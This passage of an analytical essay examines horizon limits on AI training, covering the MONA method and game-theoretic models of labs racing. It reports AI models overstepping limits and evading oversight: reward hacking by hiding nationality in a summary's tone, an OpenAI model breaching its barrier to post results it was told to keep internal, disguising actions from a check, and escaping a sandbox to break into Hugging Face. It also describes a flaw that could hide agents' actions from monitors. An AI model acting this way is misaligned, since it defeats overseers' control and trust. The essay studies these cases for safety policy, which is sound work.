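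When the measure of success is sound, keeping out brilliant strategies with a short horizon is a real loss. In 2016 DeepMind's program AlphaGo beat the Go champion Lee Sedol, and its 37th move in the second game looked like a blunder to top players until they understood it. Farquhar and colleagues think MONA would make such a move difficult or impossible to learn, because the foresight behind it surprised humans.

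Filan, who follows computer Go, thought this was a poor example, because professionals took the move seriously as soon as they saw it. Some of the new openings that Go programs discovered are better examples, because they look wrong until somebody plays out ten more moves. But ten moves is still a short horizon in a game of about two hundred. Filan suggested training a Go program on the approval of a strong amateur to see how far it could surpass the amateur. Lindner expected it could get well beyond human level with good approval, since people can judge a move more easily than invent it. He said the same of research proposals, many of which he can recognise as excellent though he would never have thought of them.

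Two theorems in Farquhar and colleagues' appendix support his optimism up to a point. If approval equals the true long-run value of each action, assuming the best possible play afterwards, MONA finds the best strategy, so the short horizon doesn't reduce performance. If approval reflects how well a particular expert would do after each action, the MONA agent does at least as well as the expert, because at each step it chooses the action that would leave the expert in the best position, and the expert's own choice is always among the options. How much performance the short horizon sacrifices therefore depends on how good the approval is.

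### The price of approval

Good approval takes a lot of resources. Farquhar and colleagues suggest that an overseer could hold a prediction market or commission a whole research project before scoring a step. Lindner told Filan that MONA probably saves some compute and that in some experiments it found good opening steps faster, but he agreed that the approval may well use more resources than this saves.

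A developer could cut the expense by basing approval on results. Farquhar and colleagues tried this in the loan task. A frozen copy of the model read each summary and made the decision, and they used the outcome as the approval for the summary. The agent again cheated by hiding nationality in the tone of its summaries, and the frozen copy responded to it. If the overseer actually carried out the whole task and scored each step by the final result, MONA would be identical to ordinary training. This gives a developer under pressure another way to lift a horizon limit while nominally keeping the one-step rule.

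The same thing can happen by accident when an overseer predicts results well without understanding what causes them. Traders in a prediction market might notice the hidden nationality in a summary, correctly forecast a high score, and bid up a step that the overseer would have rejected if anyone had explained it.

Heath tried to replace the perfect approval in the grid with learned approval. One simple statistical model estimated the chance of intended behaviour, another estimated the chance of cheating, and the difference served as the approval. In the best run the agent never cheated, but it did the job as intended only 11.9 per cent of the time, compared with 99.9 per cent under perfect approval. That run had only 1,536 training steps, compared with about a million in the original experiments, and Heath ran most settings only once. Heath points out that an agent that fails at nearly everything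 has little opportunity to cheat. The result shows that learned approval is hard to get right, but it is weak evidence of how much performance a well-trained system would lose.

### How long a step should be

Lindner told Filan that his rule is to choose the longest step in which the model could not cause a catastrophe or set up a plan that people could not undo. Finding that length requires analyzing possible threats and testing how well the overseer judges steps of different lengths. For example, a developer might stop an agent after an hour on a research task and score its approach, instead of letting it work for a day and scoring the result.

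Under this rule, the tax changes over time. Better oversight lowers the tax by making longer steps safe, but more capable models can do serious damage faster, so steps must be shorter and the tax rises.

A longer horizon doesn't always buy anything. Lindner described a choice between two paths, with rewards roughly like these:

| | Step 1 | Step 2 | Step 3 | Best path at this horizon |
|---|---|---|---|---|
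| Upper path | +1 | −10 | +100 | |
| Lower path | −1 | +10 | −100 | |
| Upper total so far | 1 | −9 | 91 | |
| Lower total so far | −1 | 9 | −91 | |
| Choice | upper | lower | upper | upper, at three steps |

An agent that looks one step ahead takes the upper path by luck and ends with 91, while one that looks two steps ahead takes the lower path and ends with −91. A laboratory that loosened its limit from one step to two would therefore get worse results here. The agent knows every reward within its horizon exactly, so this failure doesn't come from an inaccurate model, as the failures of look-ahead in Bayesian optimisation do. Lindner regards such cases as unusual, but they prevented the team from proving that a longer horizon means more capability. They also rule out a simple safety guarantee, since a cheat that takes many steps can begin with ones that look good in themselves.

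### What the tasks leave out

MONA doesn't address cheating within a single step. In the programming task, the agent sometimes cheated this way by writing a program that listed the right answer for every test. The team discouraged this by penalizing long programs, which worked because the cheat was easy to see.

The programming result also depended partly on the model that scored the tests. Filan asked why the MONA agent didn't write trivial tests, since these can be correct. Lindner thought the scoring model probably gave thorough tests higher scores even though its instructions mentioned only correctness, and the team never ran a version that rewarded correctness alone. He considers this a fair imitation of a human overseer, who would find ten identical tests odd. But an overseer who didn't favour thorough tests might not get the same result.

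The loan task may hide a drawback of short horizons. The agent succeeded even though training did not reward it for putting useful facts in its summary, because the applications were short enough to repeat almost in full. Lindner expected performance to drop with long applications and short summaries, unless the overseer also rewarded relevance. Research has many similar steps, where someone must decide what to measure and record long before anyone uses the data.

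Farquhar and colleagues also designed their tasks so that cheating would appear. They dropped a fourth task, an auction in which they expected ordinary training to teach two agents to take turns winning at very low prices, because the agents never settled into doing so. On tasks where ordinary training doesn't lead to cheating, MONA helps less and its drawbacks matter more. In a comment on the team's blog post about the method, a reader asked for experiments on tasks not chosen for being easy to cheat on. A co-author replied that they had tried more realistic settings, but that reinforcement learning over many steps was too hard at the time to get working on language models, with or without MONA. The core team had since moved on to other projects.

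### Whether developers would adopt it

Until systems are strong enough to need MONA, Farquhar and colleagues advise developers to watch for cheating and correct it. They make an exception where even rare, disguised failures would be intolerable and the monitor might miss them. They warn that training an agent against a weak monitor is like treating an infection with weak antibiotics, because the cheating that survives is the kind the monitor can't detect.

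Another reader of the blog post asked why companies weren't already using the method if it made agents more capable. One author replied that there was little serious cheating at the time, and that AI companies were nowhere near competent enough to have found every useful improvement.

Safety researchers argued about this at greater length online in February 2025. One sceptic thought that if long-horizon training caused trouble, companies would shorten the horizon without needing research on toy problems to persuade them. The sceptic also doubted that long-horizon cheating would stay hidden in the systems that matter most, and preferred to incur the alignment tax by using weaker models where possible or by tightening controls.

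One of MONA's designers replied that companies might not realise the long horizon was to blame, but could still notice the benefit of a shorter one without ever detecting the cheating. Suppose ordinary training produces a coding agent that leaves out error checks to make its programs faster. The programs later fail, and everyone blames bad luck. If the company then tries MONA, it may notice that the new agent's code causes fewer bugs and keep the method for that reason. The sceptic restated the argument, saying that by default companies would patch failures one at a time without noticing their common cause, and that no single failure would justify the cost of trying MONA. The designer accepted this as broadly accurate but thought another obstacle mattered more. A company that first tried MONA when problems appeared would probably get poor results, because it wouldn't yet know how to provide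 good approval, which somebody would have to work out in advance.

The sceptic came to think this was at least plausible, especially once failures from long-horizon training started to show up in real products. The sceptic added that competitive pressure might make quality a stronger motive than preventing catastrophe. Neither claimed to know how large the tax would be.

I find the designer's argument convincing for software, where a company can trace a bug within weeks to the code that caused it. It is weaker for science, where the equivalent of a bug is a result that other laboratories can't reproduce. Discovering the failure may take years, and by then a rival with a long-horizon system may already have the publication, the patent or the next grant.

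## When racing developers would pay the cost: the alignment tax and game theory

The usual argument that no developer would keep a horizon limit assumes that the limit slows research significantly and that the fastest laboratory wins the prize. A laboratory that keeps its limit would then lose to one that doesn't, and because every laboratory can work this out, the argument goes, none of them keeps it. Even if both assumptions hold, a laboratory still has to compare what it would win by lifting the limit with what it might lose in an accident.

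### Whether buyers want long plans

A limit barely slows research on some problems, and a developer loses sales only if customers wanted what the limit removes. In early 2023 a blogger on AI safety argued that customers often don't want it. In the classic disaster story, an AI kills everybody because it calculates that it will then have billions of years to fill the universe with paperclips. Nobody today would pay for planning on that scale, so a developer that gives it up loses practically nothing. The blogger added that constraints can make a product sell. After its first round of training, a language model can produce almost any kind of text and is nearly useless for paid work. Training it to follow instructions rules out most of that text, and customers prefer the result because it is reliable.

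A commenter replied that developers would lengthen the horizon from minutes to years in small steps, each of them profitable, and compared this to picking up pennies in front of a steamroller. In a report on whether AI systems might fake good behaviour during training, Carlsmith also expects strong incentives to lengthen the horizon, because people want AI to pursue goals such as maximising their company's profit over a year.

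A year is also about the length of a research programme. The blogger's argument works for a cap of a century, which developers would lose nothing by adopting, but such a cap would prevent very little. Another commenter thought that even an AI limited to three-month plans might see people as a threat to those plans and cut off their electricity for three months. The caps that might make a science system safer are much shorter, and they rule out plans that customers want.

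### People as the long-range planners

Two computer scientists have argued that a company could leave long-term planning to people and still compete. They imagined two firms, one with a human chief executive, AI engineers and AI advisers, and the other run entirely by AI. They accepted that AI may far surpass people at most intellectual work but doubted that this would help much with long-range strategy, because the world is chaotic. A sophisticated weather model forecasts much better than a simple one a few days ahead, but further out both do little better than the seasonal average. The scientists also cited Swedish army tests, in which men who went into jobs with longer planning horizons, such as chief executive, scored lower than those who became engineers or doctors.

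They noted that long-horizon training is itself difficult if the reward comes only at the end and any step can lead to a dead end. With a 5 per cent chance of a dead end at each step (an invented figure), a system completes 50 steps only about 8 per cent of the time, so it rarely receives a reward it can learn from.

One reader objected that technology and resources accumulate, so they don't return to an average as the weather does. Another said the argument implies that human strategists are already close to the best possible. A third said the Swedish scores prove little, because they would look the same if intelligence helped at every level but boards also selected for other qualities. The essay's own footnote on chess also counts against its argument. Teams of a person and a program used to beat programs playing alone, but there seems to have been no major tournament for such teams since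 DeepMind's AlphaZero appeared, presumably because the person no longer contributed anything. On the other side, one reader expected firms with people in charge to win business because others would trust them more.

Another objection was that a short horizon can get longer in practice. A business can reward a coding system for code that looks good to a reviewer, or it can run the code and reward the results. Giving up feedback from results may be a handicap. But if the business uses that feedback and the system learns to game the early results, the obvious fix is to wait longer before scoring it, which lengthens the horizon.

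The argument from chaos seems weaker for science than for business strategy. Nobody can predict an industry ten years ahead, but a calibrated detector will still work next month. The two computer scientists also count a scientific paper as a short-term product, although one paper can take dozens of experiments. Even if they are right, their argument supports a cap about as long as the work for one paper, which doesn't help a laboratory whose system is allowed to plan only two or three experiments.

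Carlsmith gives a version that depends less on humans being good at strategy. Like MONA, it rewards an AI only for steps that a person approves. Someone who can't work out how to make a billion dollars legally within a year, but can recognise a good next step, might still do it with such an AI. Carlsmith lists several worries, including that this AI might not compete with one trained directly on the long-term goal.

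### Whether the fastest laboratory gets the prize

Being first is worth less in some markets than the word "race" implies. An essay in Lawfare argues that AI competition has no finish line, that rivals soon copy or reverse-engineer a leader's discoveries, and that AI products have few of the network effects that keep customers with the first seller. Askell, Brundage and Hadfield (2019), in *The Role of Cooperation in Responsible AI Development*, add that a later entrant can use the leader's research for free and knows more about the market and the rules. Choi, Jeon and Menicucci (2026), in *AI Safety and Competition*, find that firms may even deliberately hold back to learn from their rivals' experiments. But speed can still bring rewards without a finish line, and Askell and colleagues think companies would hurry to stay ahead, especially when the gap between them was small.

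The blogger also thought competition was weak enough for companies to delay releases. In early 2023 a few large, cautious companies dominated the market, and OpenAI had apparently held GPT-4 for months before releasing a version through Microsoft's Bing. The blogger expected the race to turn into a cosy oligopoly soon. A commenter answered that the nuclear arms race took half a century to do that. *Racing to Ruin* (Fudenberg and Koh, 2026) opens with an exchange from January 2026 in which the heads of Google DeepMind and Anthropic both said they would favour slowing down if their rivals did too. Anthropic's Dario Amodei added that it was "very hard to have an enforceable agreement", which suggests the companies were still competing too hard to slow down without one.

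Science is closer to a true race than the chatbot market is, because patents and credit go to whoever is first. But the pressure to lift limits still depends on whether a rival is close to the same result. A laboratory with no rival on its question can keep almost any limit, while two laboratories a few weeks apart have reason to worry about a small delay.

### A game with two laboratories

An invented game shows when these pressures are strong enough to matter. Two laboratories compete for a prize worth 100. If both keep their limits, or both lift them, each wins with probability one half. A laboratory that lifts alone wins with probability p. Lifting also brings an expected accident loss of h to the laboratory that does it. Its expected payoffs are:

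| | Rival keeps the limit | Rival lifts the limit |
|---|---|---|
| Keep | 50 | 100(1 − p) |
| Lift | 100p − h | 50 − h |

In both columns, lifting changes the payoff by the same amount, so it pays whenever

$$\left(p-\tfrac{1}{2}\right)\times 100 > h$$

With h = 5, the threshold is p = 0.55. At p = 0.52, a laboratory that lifted its limit alone would get 47 instead of 50, so both keep the limit. At p = 0.9, a laboratory would get 85 by lifting alone and only 10 by keeping the limit while its rival lifted, so both lift. Each then gets 45 instead of 50, because both bear the accident risk and neither has gained on the other.

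The model of competing AI companies in Gan (2026), *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI*, can be used to convert p into time. Each month of head start multiplies a company's odds against a rival by about 1.08, so p reaches 0.55 with a lead of just under three months and 0.9 with a lead of more than two years. Gan chose this rate to make the model match an assumed racing speed, so these figures are not forecasts, but they do show that a limit can survive competition if it causes only a short delay.

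Suppose that lifting the limit also causes an expected loss of 1,000 to people outside the laboratories. The inequality doesn't change, because neither laboratory bears that loss. With p = 0.9, both would lift the limit even if the outside loss were a million. Harm to the rival doesn't affect a laboratory's decision either, for the same reason. A fine would make the laboratory bear some of the outside loss, which would raise h, but at p = 0.9 the expected fine would have to exceed 35 to change the decision.

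Concern for outsiders could also lead a laboratory to keep its limit. Askell and colleagues treat companies as pure profit-seekers only to analyse a bad case, and they point out that the people who run and work for companies care about the effects of their products. If a laboratory counted outsiders' losses at 4 per cent of their value, the outside loss of 1,000 would add 40 to h, bringing it to 45. That would exceed the gain of 40, so the laboratory would keep its limit.

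A rival's promise is worthless in the basic game, since lifting pays whatever the rival does. Askell and colleagues explain what would make promises matter. Let q be the probability that a laboratory gives to its rival's keeping the limit. Cooperating is rational if

$$q\,a+(1-q)\,b > q\,c+(1-q)\,d$$

Here a is the laboratory's payoff when both keep the limit, b when only the rival lifts it, c when only the laboratory lifts it, and d when both lift it. Cooperation is easier when the laboratory trusts its rival more (higher q), when mutual restraint is more valuable (higher a), and when being the only one to show restraint is less harmful (higher b). It is also easier when the laboratory gains less from taking advantage of a restrained rival (lower c), or when lifting the limit together is worse for everyone (lower d).

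Suppose customers shun a laboratory that is alone in lifting its limit, which lowers its payoff by another 40, but have no alternative once both laboratories have lifted theirs. At p = 0.9, lifting now brings 45 whatever the rival does, while keeping the limit brings 50q + 10(1 − q). Keeping it is better only if q is above 0.875, so a laboratory that is 80 per cent sure its rival will keep its limit still does better by lifting its own. Askell and colleagues add that real companies meet repeatedly and can retaliate, so a one-off game probably makes cooperation look harder than it is.

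### More rivals

Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman (2013), in *Racing to the Precipice*, modelled a race to build the first very powerful AI. Each of n teams has a random capability between 0 and μ and chooses a safety level s between 0 and 1. Its score is its capability minus its safety, and the highest score wins. The winner's AI works with probability s and otherwise causes a disaster. A team gets 1 if its own AI works, 0 in a disaster, and 1 − e if a rival's AI works. Here e measures enmity. When e is 0, a team doesn't mind who wins, and when e is 1, it finds losing as bad as a disaster. A horizon limit loosely fits the model as one way to raise s.

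The calculation is simplest when no team knows anybody's capability, including its own. If a team lowers its safety by a small amount ε, its chance of winning rises by ε/μ, and winning instead of a rival is worth s × e. The cut also adds ε to the risk of disaster in the 1/n of cases where the team would have won anyway. Teams stop cutting when the two effects balance:

$$\frac{\varepsilon}{\mu}\,se=\frac{\varepsilon}{n}\quad\Rightarrow\quad s=\frac{\mu}{en}$$

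If the formula gives more than 1, the teams choose complete safety. Otherwise, doubling the number of teams halves their safety. The published formulas give these probabilities of disaster for μ = 2, where the range of capability counts for twice as much as giving up all precautions:

| Teams | Enmity | Nobody knows any capability | Each knows only its own | Everyone knows everyone's |
|---|---|---|---|---|
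| 2 | 1 | 0% | 33% | 42% |
| 5 | 1 | 60% | 67% | 67% |
| 2 | 0.5 | 0% | 19% | 23% |
| 5 | 0.5 | 20% | 44% | 45% |

Extra teams raise the danger in every column, except when each team knows only its own capability and capability matters much more than risk-taking. In that case, only weak teams take risks, and a weak team seldom wins against many rivals.

Later models mostly give similar results for the effect of adding competitors. In *The AGI Race and Existential Risk*, Bueno de Mesquita, Dziuda and Polborn (2026) model firms that divide scarce resources between speed and safety. They find that splitting the same total among more firms shifts resources towards speed. Beyond a critical market size, firms in the model race even though reaching the goal has negative expected value for them.

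Gan's model covers the period between an AI that automates machine-learning engineering and one that surpasses human scientists in every field. With three companies racing, this period lasts 18 months and carries a 75 per cent probability of catastrophe. Gan takes both figures from a published scenario. The model gives 28 months and 53 per cent for two companies, and under 15 months and 81 per cent for four. These results assume that total risk at a given speed doesn't depend on the number of companies. If each new company adds its own risk instead, individual companies may slow down as the field grows, but total risk still rises in the cases Gan computed, with up to five companies.

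### What rivals know of each other

In Armstrong and colleagues' model, knowledge of developers' capabilities mostly increases the risk. When everyone's capability is public, a leader takes precautions in proportion to its lead, and one with a rival close behind takes few. Public knowledge is safer than private knowledge only when enmity is low and capability matters little.

The teams in that model choose once, so they can't respond to what they see. In *Racing to Ruin*, two firms advance their technology until they stop for good, and each sees at once when the other stops. Each wants to stop, as long as the other does, once the growth in profit from pressing on against a stationary rival no longer exceeds the risk of a disaster that ends both businesses. A firm that stops at that point knows its rival will notice and stop too, so neither goes further. If pressing on would raise profits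 by 10 per cent a year, the firms may continue until the risk of disaster reaches 10 per cent a year, well past the point where most outsiders would want them to stop.

The result depends on each firm learning quickly when its rival has stopped. If detection is too slow, there are outcomes in which neither firm ever stops and disaster is certain. Fudenberg and Koh also let each firm suspect that its rival is a type that never stops. With low trust, the firms always race to disaster. With intermediate trust, they may stop immediately or race to the end, and with high trust, two rational firms very rarely race forever. Faster detection can backfire at intermediate trust, because each firm becomes more willing to wait for its rival to stop first.

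In a second paper, *Cooperating against Catastrophe*, Fudenberg and Koh (2026) model firms that can slow down and speed up again. They find that a joint slowdown is harder to sustain when a firm can hide its progress until it releases a product, because it can build a larger lead before its rival responds.

This is a problem for horizon limits, because a developer can lengthen the effective horizon through training while leaving the one-step search unchanged. Its rivals may not notice until the discoveries appear, perhaps years later. A private agreement on horizons would therefore be especially hard to keep unless somebody could inspect the training as well as the finished system.

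People playing a simple race respond strongly to each other. Fernández Domingos and Han (2026), in *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment*, paired participants who chose between Safe, which moved them forward 1 step, and Unsafe, which moved them 1.5 steps and paid more each round. The race lasted at least five rounds and then had a 20 per cent chance of ending after each one. A player who won or tied risked a setback. The risk grew with their share of Unsafe choices, up to a maximum of 10, 60 or 90 per cent depending on the group. For example, someone in the 60 per cent group who chose Unsafe half the time faced a 30 per cent risk.

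Unsafe play was common in all three groups, and raising the maximum risk from 60 to 90 per cent made no significant difference. Separately measured attitudes to risk didn't predict Unsafe choices either. In unplanned follow-up analyses, a rival's Unsafe move raised the odds of an Unsafe reply by a factor of about 1.8 or 1.9. Players also tended to choose Unsafe more when behind. *Humans Are More Diverse* (2026) reports that frontier language models play the same game with more extreme policies than people do.

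The participants were individuals playing a short game, so the sizes of these effects are weak evidence about companies. But the pattern differs from the game with a prize of 100, where the rival's choice makes no difference. If laboratory directors react as these players did, one visible decision to lift a limit could set off others that the expected payoffs alone wouldn't justify.

### Shared stakes

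Teams that mind less about losing take fewer risks. In Armstrong and colleagues' model with five teams and no information, reducing enmity (how much teams mind losing) from 1 to 0.5 cuts the probability of disaster from 60 to 20 per cent. Armstrong and colleagues suggest joint projects, shared discoveries and mergers as ways to reduce enmity.

Firms also share a stake in avoiding an accident that would ruin them all. *Cooperating against Catastrophe* models two firms that advance while safety knowledge grows at a fixed, slower rate. The further the leading firm gets ahead of safety, the greater the risk of a disaster that permanently ends both firms' profits. When this risk is low, racing is the only equilibrium of the kind Fudenberg and Koh mainly study. At intermediate risk, racing and jointly slowing down are both stable, and at high risk only slowing down is. Faster safety progress and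 more patient firms both favour slowing down.

Suppose racing side by side raises each firm's profits by 10 per cent a year, and safety advances half as fast as a racing firm. By Fudenberg and Koh's formula, both firms would do better by keeping pace with safety once the effective risk from racing exceeded 5 per cent a year. Even then, each might still race if it expected the other to. The calculation also considers only the two firms, and Fudenberg and Koh note that slowing down would be easier if the firms counted losses to society.

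Gan is more pessimistic, partly because each company in that model sets one speed for the whole period and can't answer a rival's restraint. A catastrophe destroys every company's stake, but each company counts only its own share of the loss. Let V be the reduction in cumulative risk from one more month of delay across the industry. A company racing against N − 1 others accepts that month only if

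$$V \ge Nr+\kappa(N-1)\pi$$

while a rule that binds every company, and maximises their joint payoff, accepts it whenever V ≥ r. Here r is the monthly discount rate, κ measures how much a head start helps, and π is the prize's share of what the industry stands to gain. With three companies, r = 0.25 per cent, κ = 0.075 and π = 0.5, the racing threshold is about 8.3 per cent a month, 33 times the threshold under the common rule. If the delay came from a horizon limit, the limit would have to bring a very large gain in safety before each company adopted it separately.

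These figures assume the 75 per cent probability of catastrophe. When Gan lowers it to 25 per cent and refits the model, the racing threshold falls to 1.7 per cent a month, about seven times the threshold under the common rule.

A company that slowed down alone would lower the risk of catastrophe, but by much less than a common rule would. If one of the three companies adopted the slow pace that would be best for all of them, the others would cut the share of computing power they put into research from 50 per cent to 35 per cent. The probability of catastrophe would fall from 75 per cent to 57 per cent, whereas under a common rule it would be 6 per cent.

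Gan finds one other arrangement that slows companies to the coordinated pace: every company publishes its findings immediately, so nobody can get ahead. Academic scientists already publish a great deal, but the credit goes to whoever publishes first, so publishing spreads knowledge without removing the reason to hurry.

Funders might prefer to reward careful laboratories directly. *Industrial Policy for Advanced AI* (2023), which models computing prices and the safety tax, finds that subsidising a developer much more concerned about safety than its rivals usually makes the outcome safer. In its model, a large enough subsidy to a single developer can make disaster as unlikely as the funder wishes. But subsidising a developer that is only somewhat more careful often makes the outcome less safe. A funder that gave extra money to every laboratory with a modest horizon limit could therefore increase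 the danger.

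## How AI companies have treated long-running systems

In May 2026 OpenAI announced that one of its AI models had disproved the unit distance conjecture, a 1946 claim about how many pairs of points in a plane can be exactly one unit apart. OpenAI had designed the model to work by itself for very long periods. A limited group of staff who used it on other tasks saw it do things that nobody had authorised. OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026) describes how the company monitored the model's runs more closely instead of shortening them.

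A decision like this is in one respect better evidence than a simulated race, because the company had real time and money at stake. But companies choose what to publish about themselves, and they rarely publish the arguments that came before a decision.

### A model that kept trying

Earlier OpenAI models usually stopped and went back to the user when they ran into a restriction, but this one often kept looking for a way around it. In one test, a person had told it to report its results only inside the company, but the public instructions for the task said to post them on an outside website. The model spent an hour searching for a weakness in the barrier around it, found one, and posted the results. On another task, it tried to get hold of other systems' private solutions and disguised its actions so that an automatic check would miss them.

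OpenAI's model was working on a public contest to train a small language model in as few steps as possible. The results it posted were good, and six later record-setting entries cite them. This made the leak a substantial loss for OpenAI itself, so even a company that cared nothing for outsiders would have had a reason to prevent it.

OpenAI paused access to the model and made four changes before restoring limited access. It built new tests from the failures it had seen. It trained the model to remember its instructions over long runs, because it had found that its models got worse at this as a run went on. It added a monitor that reads the whole run and can halt it and alert the user, who decides whether the work continues. It also made long runs easier for users to inspect.

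None of the four changes reduced how long the model could work. The monitor intervenes when the model's behaviour looks wrong, whereas a horizon limit would apply however well the model behaved.

OpenAI's account covers how long the model worked, but not how many steps ahead it planned or how far ahead its training rewarded it, so the case is most relevant to a cap on unreviewed running time. If the model had been required to stop every half-hour for a person to read its record, it would have been reviewed before it found the weakness. But the reviewer might not have noticed anything, and if each review took 15 minutes, the model would have been idle for a third of the time. OpenAI wanted a model that could work for days or weeks, and a monitor that interrupts only suspicious runs takes away much less working time.

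The failures also show a problem with approving actions one at a time. OpenAI found that each step could look acceptable while the whole sequence led to something nobody would have approved, and that a model could learn what the approval system fails to catch. This is a serious objection to relying only on a person to approve each step. It is a weaker objection to Farquhar and colleagues' training method, which tries to stop an agent from learning such sequences.

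To test the new safeguards, OpenAI replayed a small set of situations where the model had misbehaved. The safeguards caught considerably more of the bad actions than before, and OpenAI judged the missed ones to be minor. It also reported no serious circumvention in the several weeks after it restored access. These results are encouraging, but a monitor built after studying certain failures should be expected to catch them, so the replay is weaker evidence about new ones. METR and Redwood Research, two organisations that evaluate AI safety, later described a flaw that could have let agents hide hundreds of actions from OpenAI's monitoring. BNN Bloomberg's *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (2026) reports that OpenAI told the two organisations it had fixed the vulnerabilities affecting its production safeguards, but they had not verified the fixes.

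The first version of the monitor was deliberately cautious, and OpenAI has since adjusted it to interrupt less often, without weakening the safeguards, according to the company. Companies would probably adjust a horizon limit in the same way, because users would see each review that found nothing as a waste of time and ask for fewer reviews.

### Two pauses in training

In July 2026, a different OpenAI research model escaped the isolated environment for a cybersecurity test and broke into systems belonging to Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. In early August, OpenAI found that it could not rule out "critical" hacking ability in Astra, an upcoming model. According to Axios' *OpenAI slows release of Astra model citing cyber capabilities* (2026), the company's safety rules required it to slow Astra's development until it had the right safeguards.

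On 18 August, OpenAI reported in *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) that it had paused reinforcement learning for two weeks on the latest models it meant to release. Its largest planned reinforcement learning run was still on hold, and many tasks involving Astra had to wait until engineers moved them to more secure systems. Smaller training runs continued, as did other research and product work, according to Fortune's *OpenAI says it paused AI training for two weeks* (2026).

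The second pause began after an incident on 20 September, when an agent in training used a configuration error to send a question to a chatbot outside its closed environment. The monitoring system raised an alert within 15 minutes, and a person acknowledged it three minutes later. TechSpot's *OpenAI pauses training after a model escaped containment* (2026) reports that the automatic shutdown failed and the run continued for another two and a half hours until somebody stopped it by hand. OpenAI suspended training and evaluation of its most capable models and any use of them with tools. It decided not to resume training the model involved and planned a fresh run.

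OpenAI restarted training and internal use on 1 October, according to KSL's *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training with enhanced security, no internet access*. By then it had used teams of AI agents to look for ways out of their restricted environments and fixed the flaws they found.

OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* set out the new conditions in November. Frontier training now runs without live internet access, and the company's strongest models continually test the barriers. A central system can stop a job's output within 35 seconds of an order to halt. A model must pass a safety review before it moves from research to staff use, and another before release. 日本時事新聞's *OpenAI、開発中AIの安全策を3段階で公表* (2026), a Japanese summary of the document, reports that OpenAI may also stop training or withhold a model if the evidence for its safety is insufficient.

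These conditions limit what a model can reach and govern how quickly people can stop it, but they still allow very large projects. OpenAI says it has strict controls in research partly because it sometimes uses bigger set-ups there than the public gets. Its example is a team of 10,000 agents working on the Navier–Stokes problem, a famous question in the mathematics of fluids.

### Whether a short pause predicts a lasting sacrifice

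The two pauses lasted a total of about 25 days. A delay that long would lower a laboratory's chance of winning from 50 per cent to about 48 per cent, at the rate used in the invented game between two laboratories. The real delay could have been shorter, since other work continued, or longer, since OpenAI's biggest run was held up for more than two weeks. Either way, a company can pause for a few weeks without expecting to lose a race.

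Unlike a pause, a horizon limit causes a delay that keeps growing. If a limit slowed research by 10 per cent, a laboratory would be 25 days behind after a little over eight months, and 50 days behind after sixteen. A company also knows that a pause will end and can tell its staff and investors so. A company's willingness to pause for a few weeks is therefore weak evidence that it would accept a permanent slowdown.

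The losses that continued after the pauses are better evidence. In August OpenAI estimated that monitoring took about 20 per cent as much computing power as the work it monitored, though the share varied widely between tasks. With a fixed supply of computing power, a company that monitored everything at that rate would get about 17 per cent less work done. A twelve-month project limited only by computing power would take more than fourteen months. So at least one leading company has accepted a continuing loss for safety about as large as the simulated loss from a short horizon in fields such as materials research.

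OpenAI might still reject a horizon limit because, unlike monitoring, it would require the company to give up the long runs it values. In fields where a system must build its own instruments before it can learn much, the loss could also be far more than 20 per cent.

OpenAI also had unusual reasons to act. Its models had already harmed outsiders, the break-in at Hugging Face had led to a Senate investigation, and by late October the company had told more than 100 organisations about unauthorised activity by its agents. By contrast, lifting a horizon limit usually wouldn't cause an incident straight away, so a company would have to keep the limit while nothing was visibly going wrong. OpenAI may also have had a commercial reason. Siddiqui (2026) reports in *OpenAI seizes on rogue AI fears, pinkie promises it's being responsible* that in September the company was so short of computing power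 that it stopped taking new subscribers to its $200 plan. Pausing training frees computing power for customers, so a slower pace may have cost OpenAI less than usual.

On 28 September OpenAI delayed the release of its model GPT-6.1 Astra after its researchers raised security concerns. The model had become more persistent in completing tasks, which the company had to weigh against unauthorised behaviour. In *OpenAI delays latest model over security concerns*, Beaumont (2026) quotes OpenAI's head of safety systems, Saachi Jain, as saying that the model "didn't quite meet the bar".

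This comes closer to a horizon limit than a general pause does, because OpenAI held back a product whose greater persistence was part of the problem. But the company did not announce a permanent limit on persistence. A delay like this gives developers time to make a persistent model behave better, and if they succeed, customers get the persistent model.

### A company that gave up a skill

In October 2026, Moonshot, an AI company in Beijing, accepted a lasting loss of ability in its new model, Kimi K3.1 Pro. Before releasing it as an open-weight model, which anyone could download and run on their own computers, the company removed material about cyberattacks from the training data. Constantin (2026) reports in *Moonshot releases Kimi K3.1 Pro and says it cut its hacking skills* that this reduced the model's score on a hacking test from 90.5 to 81 per cent.

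The previous model had scored 33 per cent. The new one scored 48 points higher, and would have scored 57.5 points higher without the cut. Moonshot therefore gave up about a sixth of the improvement and still released a model that was far better at hacking than its predecessor.

Moonshot didn't limit the model's capabilities in general. *Kimi K3.1 Pro* (Maier, 2026) notes that the model received substantially more reinforcement learning than its predecessor, across hundreds of kinds of task. Moonshot described it as its most capable open-weight model of its size. AsiaOne's *Moonshot curbs hacking ability in new Kimi model as fears grow* (2026) reports the announcement alongside growing fears that more autonomous AI could speed up hacking.

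Giving up some hacking skill is much easier than giving up research speed. Most customers who want help with a spreadsheet or a chemistry problem lose nothing if the model is worse at writing attacks. People who defend computer systems do lose something, because they need to understand how attacks work, but they are a small part of the market. Moonshot can also still use the model to improve its next one. In the invented game, reducing hacking skill lowers the expected loss from an accident and barely changes the chance of winning. A horizon limit also lowers the expected loss, but it restricts the work that wins the race.

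Moonshot also had fewer alternatives than OpenAI, which could keep a dangerous ability in its model and monitor its use. A company that runs a model on its own computers can see what people ask for and block dangerous requests, but a developer can't monitor people who have downloaded its model or take the model back. Removing a skill before release is one of the few safeguards that still work after download, although users can retrain the model. Moonshot's decision is therefore a poor guide to what a laboratory would do with a science system on its own premises, which it could monitor.

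A closer comparison would be a horizon limit that applied only to dangerous tasks. A company might well stop a system from planning long cyberattacks while letting it plan a year of materials research. Customers would hardly notice, and a rival would gain little by refusing to do the same. But part of the safety case for a horizon limit on science systems is that the danger could arise from ordinary research, which a limit on dangerous tasks alone wouldn't cover.

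### When a rival has weaker safeguards

After a 2024 summit in Seoul, twelve AI companies published safety frameworks, which set out how they will handle catastrophic risks. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray and colleagues, 2025) compares the frameworks on 65 criteria and notes that new laws increasingly treat them as a way to hold companies to account. The exceptions in the frameworks are therefore important.

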